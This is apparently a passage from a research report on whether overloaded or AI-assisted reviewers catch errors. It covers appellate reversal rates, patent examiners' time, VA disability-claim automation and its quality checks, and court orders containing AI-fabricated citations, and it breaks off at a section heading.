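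Lavie's argument relied partly on the idea that reversals take longer to write, which would tempt a hurried judge to affirm. Newman said the opposite is often true, because a judge who reverses may need to address only one winning argument, while a judge who affirms has to answer all the major ones. The four reversals he cites from his own work ran three to seven pages, and the four affirmances 20 to 35. But he chose the examples himself, and page counts are a poor measure of how long an opinion takes to write. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, which is sceptical of both Huang and Lavie, reports that reversals do take longer than affirmances in the Sixth Circuit.

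Newman's most damaging evidence is that the judges' own workload rose much less than filings did. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66% between 2001 and 2005, but many appeals never reach a panel of judges. Using the court's calendars, Newman found that panels considered only 16% more cases in the 2004–05 term than in 2000–01, and that the average number per judge at each sitting rose by 17%. An increase of about a sixth in the judges' work seems unlikely to have eliminated nearly two-fifths of civil reversals. The pressure may have fallen mostly on the staff who screen and prepare cases, a possibility that Huang leaves open, or his estimate may be too high. The vacancy crisis is better evidence of how judges' workload affects review because it directly reduced the number of judges.

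The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog adds that reversal rates vary too much from year to year for anyone to detect a small effect. It cites the Second Circuit's civil reversal rate, which jumped from under 3% to over 11% in 2005. Huang counted reversals and remands together because courts sometimes use the two words interchangeably. If the blog's percentages leave out remands, a change in labelling could have caused much of the jump.

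### A replication with two sets of data

In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) recreated Huang's count of Second Circuit reversals from the courts' administrative records and found the same two dips, during the vacancies and during the surge. But the count stayed flat throughout in data from CourtListener, a free online collection of court opinions.

Howell attributes the difference to gaps in CourtListener, which has nearly all the opinions that set precedents but far fewer of the others. Both results could also be right if the court kept reversing in important cases and cut back in routine ones, because the fall would then show up only in the complete records. That pattern would fit a court rationing its attention, but Howell didn't test for it. The replication confirms that Huang described the official data correctly, but it can't confirm that workload caused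 the dips, since it relies on the same events.

Howell then tested the reverse, whether courts overturn more decisions after they gain judges. The study covers over 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Howell reports in the text that each added judgeship raised the reversal rate by 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from –0.3 to +1.3, but the results table gives 0.3. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Only four of the courts ever gained four or more judges at once, and the software's classification of outcomes differed from Howell's own in about 14% of a test sample.

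One smaller result fits Huang's account. In 1979, the Ninth Circuit set up a separate panel for bankruptcy appeals, which reduced the workload of its ordinary panels. In Howell's comparison of individual opinions, the circuit's reversal rate in other cases then rose by 1.5 points relative to the other circuits, but in a comparison of yearly averages the effect was small and not statistically significant.

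The Second Circuit probably reversed less often when it was short of time. Huang and Lavie agree on the direction of the effect, and the reversal rate's recovery after the vacancies supports it. Its size is much less certain, with estimates for all civil appeals ranging from 1.3 to about four percentage points. Huang and Lavie disagree about whether the Ninth Circuit reversed less at all.

### Patent examiners with less time

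Patent examination shows more clearly how having less time per case affects individual reviewers. An examiner at the US Patent Office decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, mainly by searching earlier patents and publications. The office sets the hours for each application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, with higher grades getting fewer hours.

| Pay grade | Hours for a simple field (compound tools) | Hours for a complex field (artificial intelligence) |
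| --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between roughly 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners could not produce the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners weren't getting better inventions.

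Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. At GS-14, when they had about half as many hours per application as at GS-7, their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher. Part of that increase could reflect growing experience, and it was 10.3 points when Frakes and Wasserman also controlled for years of service. Both increases are large relative to the overall grant rate of 68%.

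Promotion gives examiners less time per application, but it also brings higher pay and, at the top grades, the authority to sign decisions without a colleague's approval. That authority doesn't explain why grant rates also rose after the lower promotions, which don't change who signs. Higher pay is an unlikely explanation too, because examiners get further raises within a grade without losing any time per application, and their grant rates eventually fell over those years. At GS-14, the rate was more than five points lower by the ninth year than just after the promotion. Less time per application is therefore the most convincing explanation.

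When examiners had fewer hours, they also contributed a smaller share of the earlier patents and publications cited in each new patent, which suggests that they searched less. They made fewer objections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare because the examiner often has to combine several earlier sources.

To judge the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where examiners apply similar rules and spend more on each application. American patents granted after the time-cutting promotions were less likely to succeed there, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker on average. This decline is better evidence than any single foreign refusal, which doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid. Disagreement between patent offices is common, and only 44% of the American patents in this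 group succeeded in both Europe and Japan.

Under American law, an examiner must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, so examiners who run out of time grant too many patents rather than making random mistakes in both directions. Appeals courts may similarly affirm too many decisions when short of time, because they affirm unless the appellant shows an error. An official who can approve an AI-drafted denial with a signature, but has to write an explanation to reject it, would face the same pressure to approve the denial.

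### Extra cases without extra tools

When the appeals courts got more cases and the examiners got fewer hours, neither had software that could do part of the work. AI tools might be able to. A reviewer whose caseload rises by 50% has a third less time for each case, but can review just as thoroughly if a tool saves that much time. By Newman's count, the Second Circuit's judges would have needed to save only about 15% of their time per case to offset the surge. Review can keep up as long as reviewers' capacity grows as fast as their caseload, which it did not in 2002.

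However, a time-saving tool helps little unless it speeds up the work that reviewers skip when hurried. A tool that finds earlier patents would replace some of the search that hurried examiners skipped. Faster drafting of opinions would have done little for them, because granting a patent already required almost no writing. Saving time also does little to catch errors that reviewers share.

AI can also add to the caseload, and there is now fairly strong evidence that it does. People without lawyers, excluding prisoners, filed an average of about 23,000 federal lawsuits a year from 2005 to 2022. They filed 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), which reports Shah and Levy's counts. The 2026 count had reached 29,323 by May, a pace of about 44,000 a year if the counts follow the courts' fiscal year, which starts in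 October, or about 70,000 if they follow the calendar year.

It is harder to show that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group like Huang's nine other courts. Shah and Levy therefore call their findings descriptive. But the self-represented share had been stable for two decades, including through the 2008 financial crisis, before it began to climb. The rise is also concentrated where one would expect if AI were responsible, in cases that mostly require a clear account of what happened, such as consumer credit and foreclosure disputes. It is nearly absent from patent and securities fraud cases. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, cites a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, in which self-represented employment suits rose 49% in 2025.

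Shah and Levy also ran a random sample of 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026 through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It flagged only one of 800 complaints from before capable chatbots existed, so false alarms can't explain the rise. Still, some of the people who used AI would have sued anyway.

So far, the increase is much smaller than the 2002 surge. Federal trial courts receive about 300,000 civil suits a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The extra 18,500 or so self-represented suits in 2025 therefore added around 6%, compared with over 40% in Huang's two courts. The added workload is probably greater than 6%, because judges must read self-represented complaints generously and often explain the procedure. Most of these suits are new disputes, not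 appeals, so they are evidence of pressure on trial judges more than on the people who review those judges' decisions.

### Delay, delegation and deference

Reviewers with too many cases can let them wait, hand them to someone else or review them less closely. The strongest evidence on AI-driven filings is about waiting. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending any faster. If the average case lasts as long as it used to and people file 80% more of them, about 80% more will eventually be open at any one time. That increase doesn't show that each case is taking longer.

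Courts commonly delegated work to staff long before AI. Staff attorneys in the federal appeals courts usually guide self-represented appeals, and Huang notes that judges rarely publish opinions in these appeals. If more self-represented litigants appeal, much of the extra work will go to staff without any change in the rules.

The Second Circuit eventually responded to the immigration surge by putting asylum cases on a separate calendar without oral argument, starting in September 2005. Each week it sent several panels a batch of 12 cases, later reduced to nine, and any judge on the panel could move a case to the ordinary calendar. Newman reports that judges did this 109 times in 2006 and 13 times in 2016, and he attributes the decline to the court having settled most of the legal questions. Pending agency appeals in the Second Circuit fell from 4,924 at the end of 2004 to 732 in mid-2016,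 while those in the Ninth Circuit fell only from 6,509 to 4,890.

These figures show that the Second Circuit solved its delay problem, but they don't show whether its judges read the asylum cases as carefully as before. The approach also worked partly because the cases raised similar questions. Suits drafted with AI cover many subjects, so they would be harder to sort onto a separate calendar.

Deference is the hardest response to detect. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end, so there is no obvious sign that trial judges have become stricter with them. But Huang's results are a reason to check other cases too, since the immigration surge affected businesses and injured people who had nothing to do with it. A researcher could track reversals in appeals where both sides have lawyers, comparing the courts where self-represented filings have grown most with those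 where they have grown least. Judging by the vacancy crisis, any effect could appear within a year or two.

Courts and legislatures may also try to reduce the number of cases. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) predicts that they will adjust what he calls "legal thermostats" by raising fees, demanding more detail in complaints or narrowing the rights that people can sue over. He argues that courts have often reacted to surges in litigation this way. These measures would protect the time that judges spend on each remaining case, but people with good claims could lose the chance to bring them, and reversal rates would not count those lost claims. Arbel would prefer courts to use AI to manage cases and assist in judges' chambers, so that they can handle more disputes without cutting back people's rights.

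## What happened when veterans' disability claims were sped up

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software to do part of the work, unlike the hurried appeals courts and patent examiners. Its disability system is the fullest current test of layered review with a faster first stage. Between January 2025 and March 2026, VA cut its average time to decide a claim by 43%, with fewer claims staff.

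### From claim to court

A veteran who believes her service damaged her knee files a claim with the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that pays benefits. If she disagrees with the decision, she can ask for a higher-level review, in which a more senior adjudicator makes a new decision from the same evidence. She can also file a supplemental claim with new evidence, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. She can appeal the Board's decision to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of VA.

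| Stage | What the decision-maker considers | Outcomes, fiscal year 2025 unless stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | All the evidence | About 62% approved |
| Higher-level review | The existing file only | 24% of 283,975 granted |
| Supplemental claim | The file and new evidence | 48% of 685,669 granted at least in part |
| Board | The file, plus new evidence or a hearing if the veteran chooses | 27% granted, 10% partly granted and partly remanded, 29% remanded, 20% denied |
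| Court | The Board's record | About 80% returned to the Board (2020–2022) |

The approval rate for claims comes from *VA Processes Record-Breaking Number of Disability Claims This Year* (2025), and the court's figure comes from GAO. The other figures come from *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* by Hennings (2026), who compiled them from VA's reports. Hennings is a former Board judge whose law firm represents veterans.

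Under the current rules, the Board's involvement ends when it remands a case. The case goes back to the benefits staff as a supplemental claim, and a veteran who loses again has to start a new appeal. VA times each of these steps separately and counts a claim as backlogged only after 125 days, so a case that takes two rounds of 80 days never appears in the backlog, even though the veteran has waited at least 160 days.

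### What the software does

VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the person deciding the claim. It now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that reports on the military. Other software fetches medical records and sends claims to whichever office has capacity.

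VA's senior benefits official, Margarita Devlin, told Congress in March 2026 that a person makes every decision to deny a claim. She said automation lets staff see all the information "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical records," according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. But a claims processor who reads only the summary sheet will miss anything the sheet leaves out, such as the injured warehouse worker's scan.

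VA's inspector general found in 2023 that the tool missed relevant information, overlooked duplicates and picked out false evidence, and that inaccurate decisions followed. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed. The inspector general accepted VA's changes to the tool in December 2025, but in November 2026 VA employees were still describing mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to their denial, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). These accounts show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are.

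### Faster decisions and a higher score

VA has strong evidence that it sped up claims. The average claim took 141.5 days when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, 80.7 days in March 2026, and 78.6 days at the end of May 2026, according to The American Legion (2026), a veterans' organisation. VA completed 3,001,734 compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, 21% more than the previous record, set a year earlier. Audacy's *Backlog of veterans waiting for benefits reduced by 57 percent, VA says* reports that VA's accuracy score rose from 91.6% to 93.5% over the same year. The score reached 94.02% by March 2026.

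Devlin credits automation, which plausibly explains the time saved. Paul Shute, who used to run benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that most of a claim's waiting time was spent gathering and interpreting evidence, and that the decision itself was quick. Software that fetches a hospital record in a day instead of a month saves time without anyone reading less carefully.

Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, replied that the backlog had fallen mostly because VA was getting through a surge of claims. The PACT Act of 2022 had made millions of veterans newly eligible for benefits because of toxic exposure during their service, and Takano said VA's own projections that year had anticipated both the rise in the backlog and the fall.

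The timing partly supports Takano. The backlog was above 400,000 in March 2024. VA says it fell 66% between January 2025 and March 2026, to under 90,000, so it must have been about 265,000 when the new administration took office. It had already fallen by at least 135,000 in the ten months before that. But it kept falling afterwards, even as VA lost staff.

### Why accuracy is both 94% and 83%

VA publishes two accuracy rates. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* makes clear that the 94% rate counts issues, meaning the individual medical conditions in a claim. The other rate counts whole claims, so a claim with five conditions counts as wrong if staff get one of them wrong. That rate was 84% when The War Horse checked in spring 2026 and about 83% when NOTUS published *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* that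 summer.

The two figures are consistent. If staff decide each issue correctly 94% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they get every issue in a three-issue claim right 83% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). The rate for whole claims is usually more informative for a veteran waiting for a payment.

Both rates have improved since 2024, when the whole-claim rate fell to about 79%. At that rate, about 523,000 of the 2.49 million claims VA completed in fiscal year 2024 would contain an error, compared with about 510,000 of the three million completed in 2025 at a rate of 83%. These estimates are rough because neither rate is an annual average and the totals include pension claims. They suggest that higher accuracy roughly offset the higher volume, so about as many flawed decisions reached the later stages as before.

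VA and its inspector general disagree about whether the scores capture the errors that matter. VA says the scores come from a random sample large enough to be reliable. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits for the inspector general, told NOTUS that VA's reviewers use a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from policy or law. "We find a higher error rate," she said. The Board's earlier quality review had the same weakness, and its score was still 94% in 2018, after the Board increased its output by 62% in a year, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

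A lenient checklist can still show a trend if VA applies it the same way every year, so the rise since 2024 is some evidence that first decisions have improved. But the checklist would not detect an increase in the kinds of error it leaves out.

Outside audits also find errors that no veteran would appeal. Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment*, reports that VA made at least one error in each of 17,900 decisions on claims for painful scars between June 2024 and May 2025, and that the errors led to overpayments.

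### More work for the reviewers

NOTUS reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews has doubled since January 2025. Part of the increase follows from faster first decisions. Devlin says veterans appeal about 11% of decisions, the same share as before, so 21% more decisions should produce about 21% more appeals. That isn't enough to double the queue, so either veterans now ask for this kind of review more often or the reviewers are taking longer.

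The queue can grow while reviewers still meet their deadline. If the average review went from 40 days to 80, the number pending would double even with no extra requests, and most reviews could still finish within VA's 125-day target. Reviewers met that target in 97.8% of cases in fiscal year 2025, while completing 30% more reviews than the year before. The share of reviews that veterans won rose from 22.5% to 24.2%, but it has risen every year since 2019, so the latest rise is weak evidence of any effect from the recent speed-up.

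VA is also denying a larger share of claims. Internal data obtained by NOTUS show that it denied 35% in fiscal year 2024, 38% in 2025 and 39% in the last three months of 2025. In those three months it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same period two years earlier, but granted 9,000 fewer. Critics see this as a sign that staff deny claims to save time. It could also mean that the veterans with the clearest PACT Act claims filed first. To find out which explanation is right, VA would have to re-examine a random sample of denials, as health inspectors did for Medicare Advantage.

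A fast second review can miss evidence, as it did for Paul Rushing, a veteran who had a stroke at 54. VA first denied his claim, citing medical issues unrelated to his own. In July 2026 he sent VA a supporting note from one of its own doctors. VA denied the claim again within days, and documents seen by NOTUS show that the adjudicator had not assessed the note.

### Higher quotas at the Board

The Board's staff attorneys read the files and draft its decisions. Massey, the president of Local 17 of the American Federation of Government Employees, testified that their annual quota was 125 cases before the appeals system changed in 2017, 169 from fiscal year 2018, and 156 from 2021 to 2024. An alternative quota counted issues instead of cases.

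A quota of 156 cases a year is three a week. VA confirmed to The War Horse that it now expects top attorneys to average four a week. In a 40-hour week with no other duties, the increase cuts the time for each case from just over 13 hours to ten. A VA spokesman said the increase reflects what the most experienced attorneys can do.

The pressure began before the change of administration. In May 2024, Board managers proposed abolishing the issue-based quota and enforcing the case quota every four months, according to AFGE Local 17's *Performance Standards Changes*. The union's formal complaint, *Step 3 Grievance for unilaterally changing a critical element* (Massey, 2025), is dated two weeks before the inauguration. NOTUS reports that VA raised the quota again after ending its union contracts in 2025.

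In June 2026, 93% of Board attorneys who answered a survey said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal, and 97% said the quotas had made errors more likely. Massey's union, which was already fighting the quotas, commissioned the survey. Action Network's *Veterans Deserve a Thorough Review of Their Appeals*, a campaign letter that uses the results to ask Congress for an inquiry, puts the number of respondents at just over 300. The Board has roughly 1,000 attorneys, and those most unhappy with the quotas had the most reason to reply. But even if everyone who didn't answer disagreed, about 28% of the Board's attorneys would still say they don't have time for the review the law requires.

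The survey recorded opinions rather than errors, but one attorney told NOTUS that under the quota, attorneys now remand a case at the first mistake they find and don't look for others, which are "someone else's problem". For example, if a file lacks a medical opinion and also has the wrong start date, an attorney might remand it for the opinion alone. The benefits staff would then get the opinion but repeat the wrong date, and the veteran would have to appeal again.

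Busy judges in Huang's study seemed to affirm more often. At the Board, however, a remand can take less work than a full decision, so busy attorneys may send back more cases while checking each less thoroughly. A rising remand rate there could therefore be a sign of weaker review.

### What the court's figures can show

NOTUS reports that 9,600 of the more than 10,000 appeals the court received in fiscal year 2025 contained errors. That would be up to 96%, well above GAO's figure of about 80%. GAO's figure is safer to rely on, because NOTUS doesn't attribute its number to the court's annual report or any other document. The NOTUS number is also hard to interpret, since the court could not have found errors in nearly all the appeals it received that year unless it had already decided nearly all of them.

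The court returns most of the Board decisions that reach it, but veterans appeal only 8–9% of the Board's decisions. If the court returns 80% of those, it returns about 7% of all Board decisions. Hennings also cites research showing that, after a remand, the Board often reaches the same result with better reasons.

None of this yet tests the speed-up of 2025. In mid-2024, the Board took an average of 866 days to decide an appeal without a hearing or new evidence, and 1,089 days with a hearing. It has since become faster, but most of the cases that reached the court in fiscal year 2025 must have begun with claims that VA decided years earlier. If hurried decisions in 2025 contained more errors, many of those errors would not have reached the court by the end of 2026.

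### Automated death benefits

VA automates claims from the families of dead veterans even further. If service caused or contributed to the death, the surviving spouse, child or parent can receive a monthly payment. Since 2020, software has been able to read the application and death certificate, apply fixed rules, grant the benefit and send the letter with nobody involved. The software can't refuse a claim, and any claim it can't grant goes to a person.

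The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined roughly 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. It found a legal or procedural fault in at least 8,000 of them. The title of WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* is misleading, because the inspectors concluded that the evidence supported most of the grants.

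They had checked a random sample of 160 decisions. Half involved high blood pressure, where early tests had suggested a higher risk of mistakes, and the estimates are adjusted for this.

| Fault | Decisions in the sample (of 160) | Estimate for all 8,119 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence not listed as the rules required | 160 | 8,119 |
| No full written explanation | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
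| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

Only the last row involves money. The best estimate is that about 5% of the decisions led to a wrong payment, but this is based on only nine cases, so the plausible range is 1.5% to 9%. The inspectors therefore reported a cautious minimum of 2%, worth at least $2.7 million. That sum includes both underpayments and overpayments. Some survivors should have received nothing, while others got the wrong start date or missed an allowance for a carer. The inspectors didn't estimate how many fell into each group, so the number of people wrongly found eligible is unknown.

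A lawyer quoted by WFDD described one wrong grant. The veteran had high blood pressure that VA had already linked to his service. His death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, as the cause of death, but the software treated the two conditions as the same.

Of the other faults, a summary sheet in the wrong order harms nobody directly. VA dropped the requirement for a full written explanation in March 2025, after the inspectors had shared their results. Staff who decided claims by hand had often ignored it too. The missing favourable findings matter more, because favourable findings bind later decision-makers. A widow who disputes the start date of her payments has a stronger case if she can show what VA has already accepted. VA maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, which doesn't specify how many favourable findings a letter must contain.

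### Why the quality checks missed the faults

VA checked its automated decisions with a separate, shorter checklist. Reviewers asked whether the software had read the documents correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. They didn't check whether the letter listed the evidence properly or included the favourable findings, so a letter with either fault could pass every time.

VA reasoned that the checklists for human work test for inconsistency between people, which software doesn't have. That is true, but software that follows a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case. A reviewer who checks only that the software followed the rule will approve all of those mistakes, so this is a shared error.

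The short checklist explains the wrong payments less well, because reviewers were supposed to check whether each grant was correct. They may have looked at too few cases or accepted the same weak evidence that the software did.

A VA analyst noticed the main fault in April 2020 and reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Officials decided that the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement, and closed the report the same month. Appeals were unlikely to reveal the problem, because survivors who have just won their benefits have little reason to complain about the letter.

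The inspectors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar faults. In July 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the checklist, but the one on fixing the automation remained open.

### Separating automation from the other causes

Automation clearly caused the faults in the death-benefit letters, because no employee handled those claims, the same omission appeared in all 160 sampled decisions, and the original sample predates the staff cuts and higher quotas of 2025. But the inspectors didn't take a matching sample of claims decided by people, so the results don't show that the software makes more wrong payments than staff do.

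Staff also make mistakes that the software has warned them about. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined cases from mid-2024 in which claims processors overrode a warning or a calculated result. When the warning was about an unnecessary medical re-examination or rating the same symptoms twice, they were wrong to override it in an estimated 5,200 of 26,600 cases. In 2020, before the recent push for speed, VA had stopped requiring its quality teams to check overrides.

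The Board's attorneys say they have less time for fresh review mainly because of the quotas. Automation at the first stage may indirectly reduce that time further by increasing the number of cases that reach them.

A new law and new staff probably explain much of the earlier fall in accuracy. VA's accuracy score for individual issues was about 97% in spring 2022 and fell to 90% by the end of the Biden administration. During that period, the PACT Act brought in many claims with complicated rules, and VA hired about 10,000 claims processors who had to learn the job. Better software could explain the later recovery, but so could the new processors' growing experience.

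The effects of staff cuts are harder to isolate. VA had 21,908 claims processors at the start of fiscal year 2025 and 19,804 by late July. From May, it required them to work up to 25 hours of overtime a month. Even with full overtime, the smaller staff would work only about 3% more hours than the original staff would with none, yet output for the year rose 21%. Longer hours can't explain most of that increase. Better tools, more experienced staff, easier claims and less careful reading could each have contributed, but the national totals don't show how much each one did.

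VA probably has the data for a better study, because it introduced Automated Decision Support for some medical conditions before others. A researcher could compare how often reviewers overturned decisions on each condition before and after the tool was introduced, using conditions not yet covered to account for the overtime, quotas and staff losses that affected all claims. A random audit of decisions on the same conditions would also reveal errors that nobody appealed. The results would be useful soon, because VA expects generative AI to take on "preliminary adjudication" as well, according to GAO testimony from July 2026.

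## Whether human reviewers catch the errors AI makes

VA's main reassurance about automation is that a person still makes every decision to deny a claim. That person is a useful second check only if she notices the software's mistakes. The more often she misses the same things the software does, the less her review adds.

### When two checks fail together

Suppose two reviewers check every decision, and each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 80% of whatever the first let through, and 4% of errors survive. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share that survives is

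m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. The first term, m², is the overlap that chance alone would produce. With identical misses the overlap would be m, so shared blind spots can add at most m(1 − m), and ρ is the fraction of that maximum they do add. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. (Ghanem's ratio, which uses the same letter for a different quantity, would be 3 here, because 12% is three times 4%.)

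| Correlation | Errors that survive if each reviewer misses 20% | Errors that survive if each misses 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, independently of each other, together let through 4%, which is less than the 5.5% let through by two who each miss 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. An agency could therefore gain more from making its reviewers independent than from making each of them more careful.

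Some correlation between reviewers' misses is normal even if the reviewers never speak, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the rest. Each then misses 20% of all errors, but 8% get past both, which is a correlation of 0.25. Working from the same AI summary would raise the correlation further, as would showing the second reviewer the first one's answer.

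### The Mississippi restraining order

The best-documented failure of this kind arose in a lawsuit that teachers, students and others brought over House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025, federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order that suspended the law.

The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. It attributed to the law four phrases that appear nowhere in it, including "critical race theory". It also said, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law, and cited declarations from four people who, the appeals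 court later said, "may not even exist".

Wingate (2025) explained what had happened in a letter that October, after a senator asked. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to compile information from the case docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but his staff had posted this one before any of that review.

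The state's lawyers flagged the errors on 22 July, two days after the order. The next day Wingate replaced it with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, and removed the original from public view. The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals court decision. In *AI ruling?*, written for the news site Mississippi Today, Vance and Bose (2025) reported that they had searched for the case and it didn't seem to exist.

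Wingate refused to put the original order back on the docket. He called the mistakes clerical and relied on a rule that lets judges correct oversights, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He then granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until the case ended, and the state appealed.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the trial court to give the case to a different judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". It didn't decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. Mississippi can now enforce the law while the case continues, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

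### Which layers worked

The review in the judge's chambers caught no errors because the draft never went through it. The formula above assumes that every reviewer looks at every decision. When staff accidentally bypass a layer, its miss rate for that decision is 100%.

The state's lawyers caught the errors in the order. They knew who was in the case, they were defending the statute that the order misquoted, and they had just lost. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also have seen that the order listed the wrong plaintiffs, but they had less reason to scrutinize a ruling in their favor. They did not oppose the state's motion to correct it.

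The judge's correction missed one of the inventions in the order, and reporters found it within days. Somebody in his chambers should have looked up every citation after the first warning.

*Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the appeals court responded forcefully, telling the lawyers through its clerk to prepare to argue about a new judge. But the court was relying on what other people had discovered. The panel called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later filing, since the public docket no longer had one.

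Catching the errors therefore depended almost entirely on an alert opponent with a staff of lawyers. If the losing side had been like the debt defendants in Los Angeles, 94% of whom never respond, the first order might have stood as written.

It is less clear that AI led to a wrong result. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the appeals court that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. One of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The majority also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, a mistake judges can make without AI. The fabrications the majority listed were in the restraining order and its corrected version, so the case is better evidence of how fabrications get into rulings than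 of how often they change the outcome.

Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts should stop invented cases, since staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, as long as no draft skips this step. The new process will be less effective against false descriptions of the record unless the second clerk also checks the draft against the parties' filings.

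### Two invented cases in a Georgia divorce

In a Georgia divorce case, a party's lawyer submitted invented law and the judge adopted it. Nimat Shahid moved to Texas after separating from her husband. He filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified her only by publication, and the court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

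The trial court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the husband's lawyer had cited both cases in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order as well. The judge therefore had two chances to look the cases up.

The court granted Shahid permission to appeal, and her brief pointed out that the cases were fictitious. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented citations supported a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. In June 2025 the appeals court vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allow. It suspected that AI had written the brief but made no finding about how the false cases got into the order.

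As in Mississippi, the trial judge missed the fabrication, the losing side found it, and the appeals court acted on that discovery.

### What obvious errors say about subtle ones

Invented cases are easy to detect by looking them up, but both courts missed them before issuing their orders. The judge evidently signed without trying to read the two Georgia cases, because trying would have revealed that they didn't exist. The same judge would just as easily have signed an order that misdescribed a real case.

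The opponents' success may not extend to subtler mistakes. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued a ruling in a securities case and later withdrew it. According to a letter of inquiry from Senator Grassley (2025), the defendants' lawyers had written to the judge about three weeks after the ruling, saying that it misstated the outcomes of real cases, attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and credited the defendants with statements they had never made. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the longer delay makes sense because checking what a case decided requires reading it.

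Shahid may have been lucky that the errors in her case were so blatant. She had not provided a transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the judge handled the evidence properly. The court held that the two invented cases overcame this presumption. If the order had cited real law but exaggerated how hard her husband had searched for her, the appeals court would probably have left it in place.

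As AI tools invent fewer cases, the mistakes that remain will be harder for opponents to spot. A drop in embarrassing citations would then be weak evidence that misread records were becoming less common.

### How people respond to wrong advice

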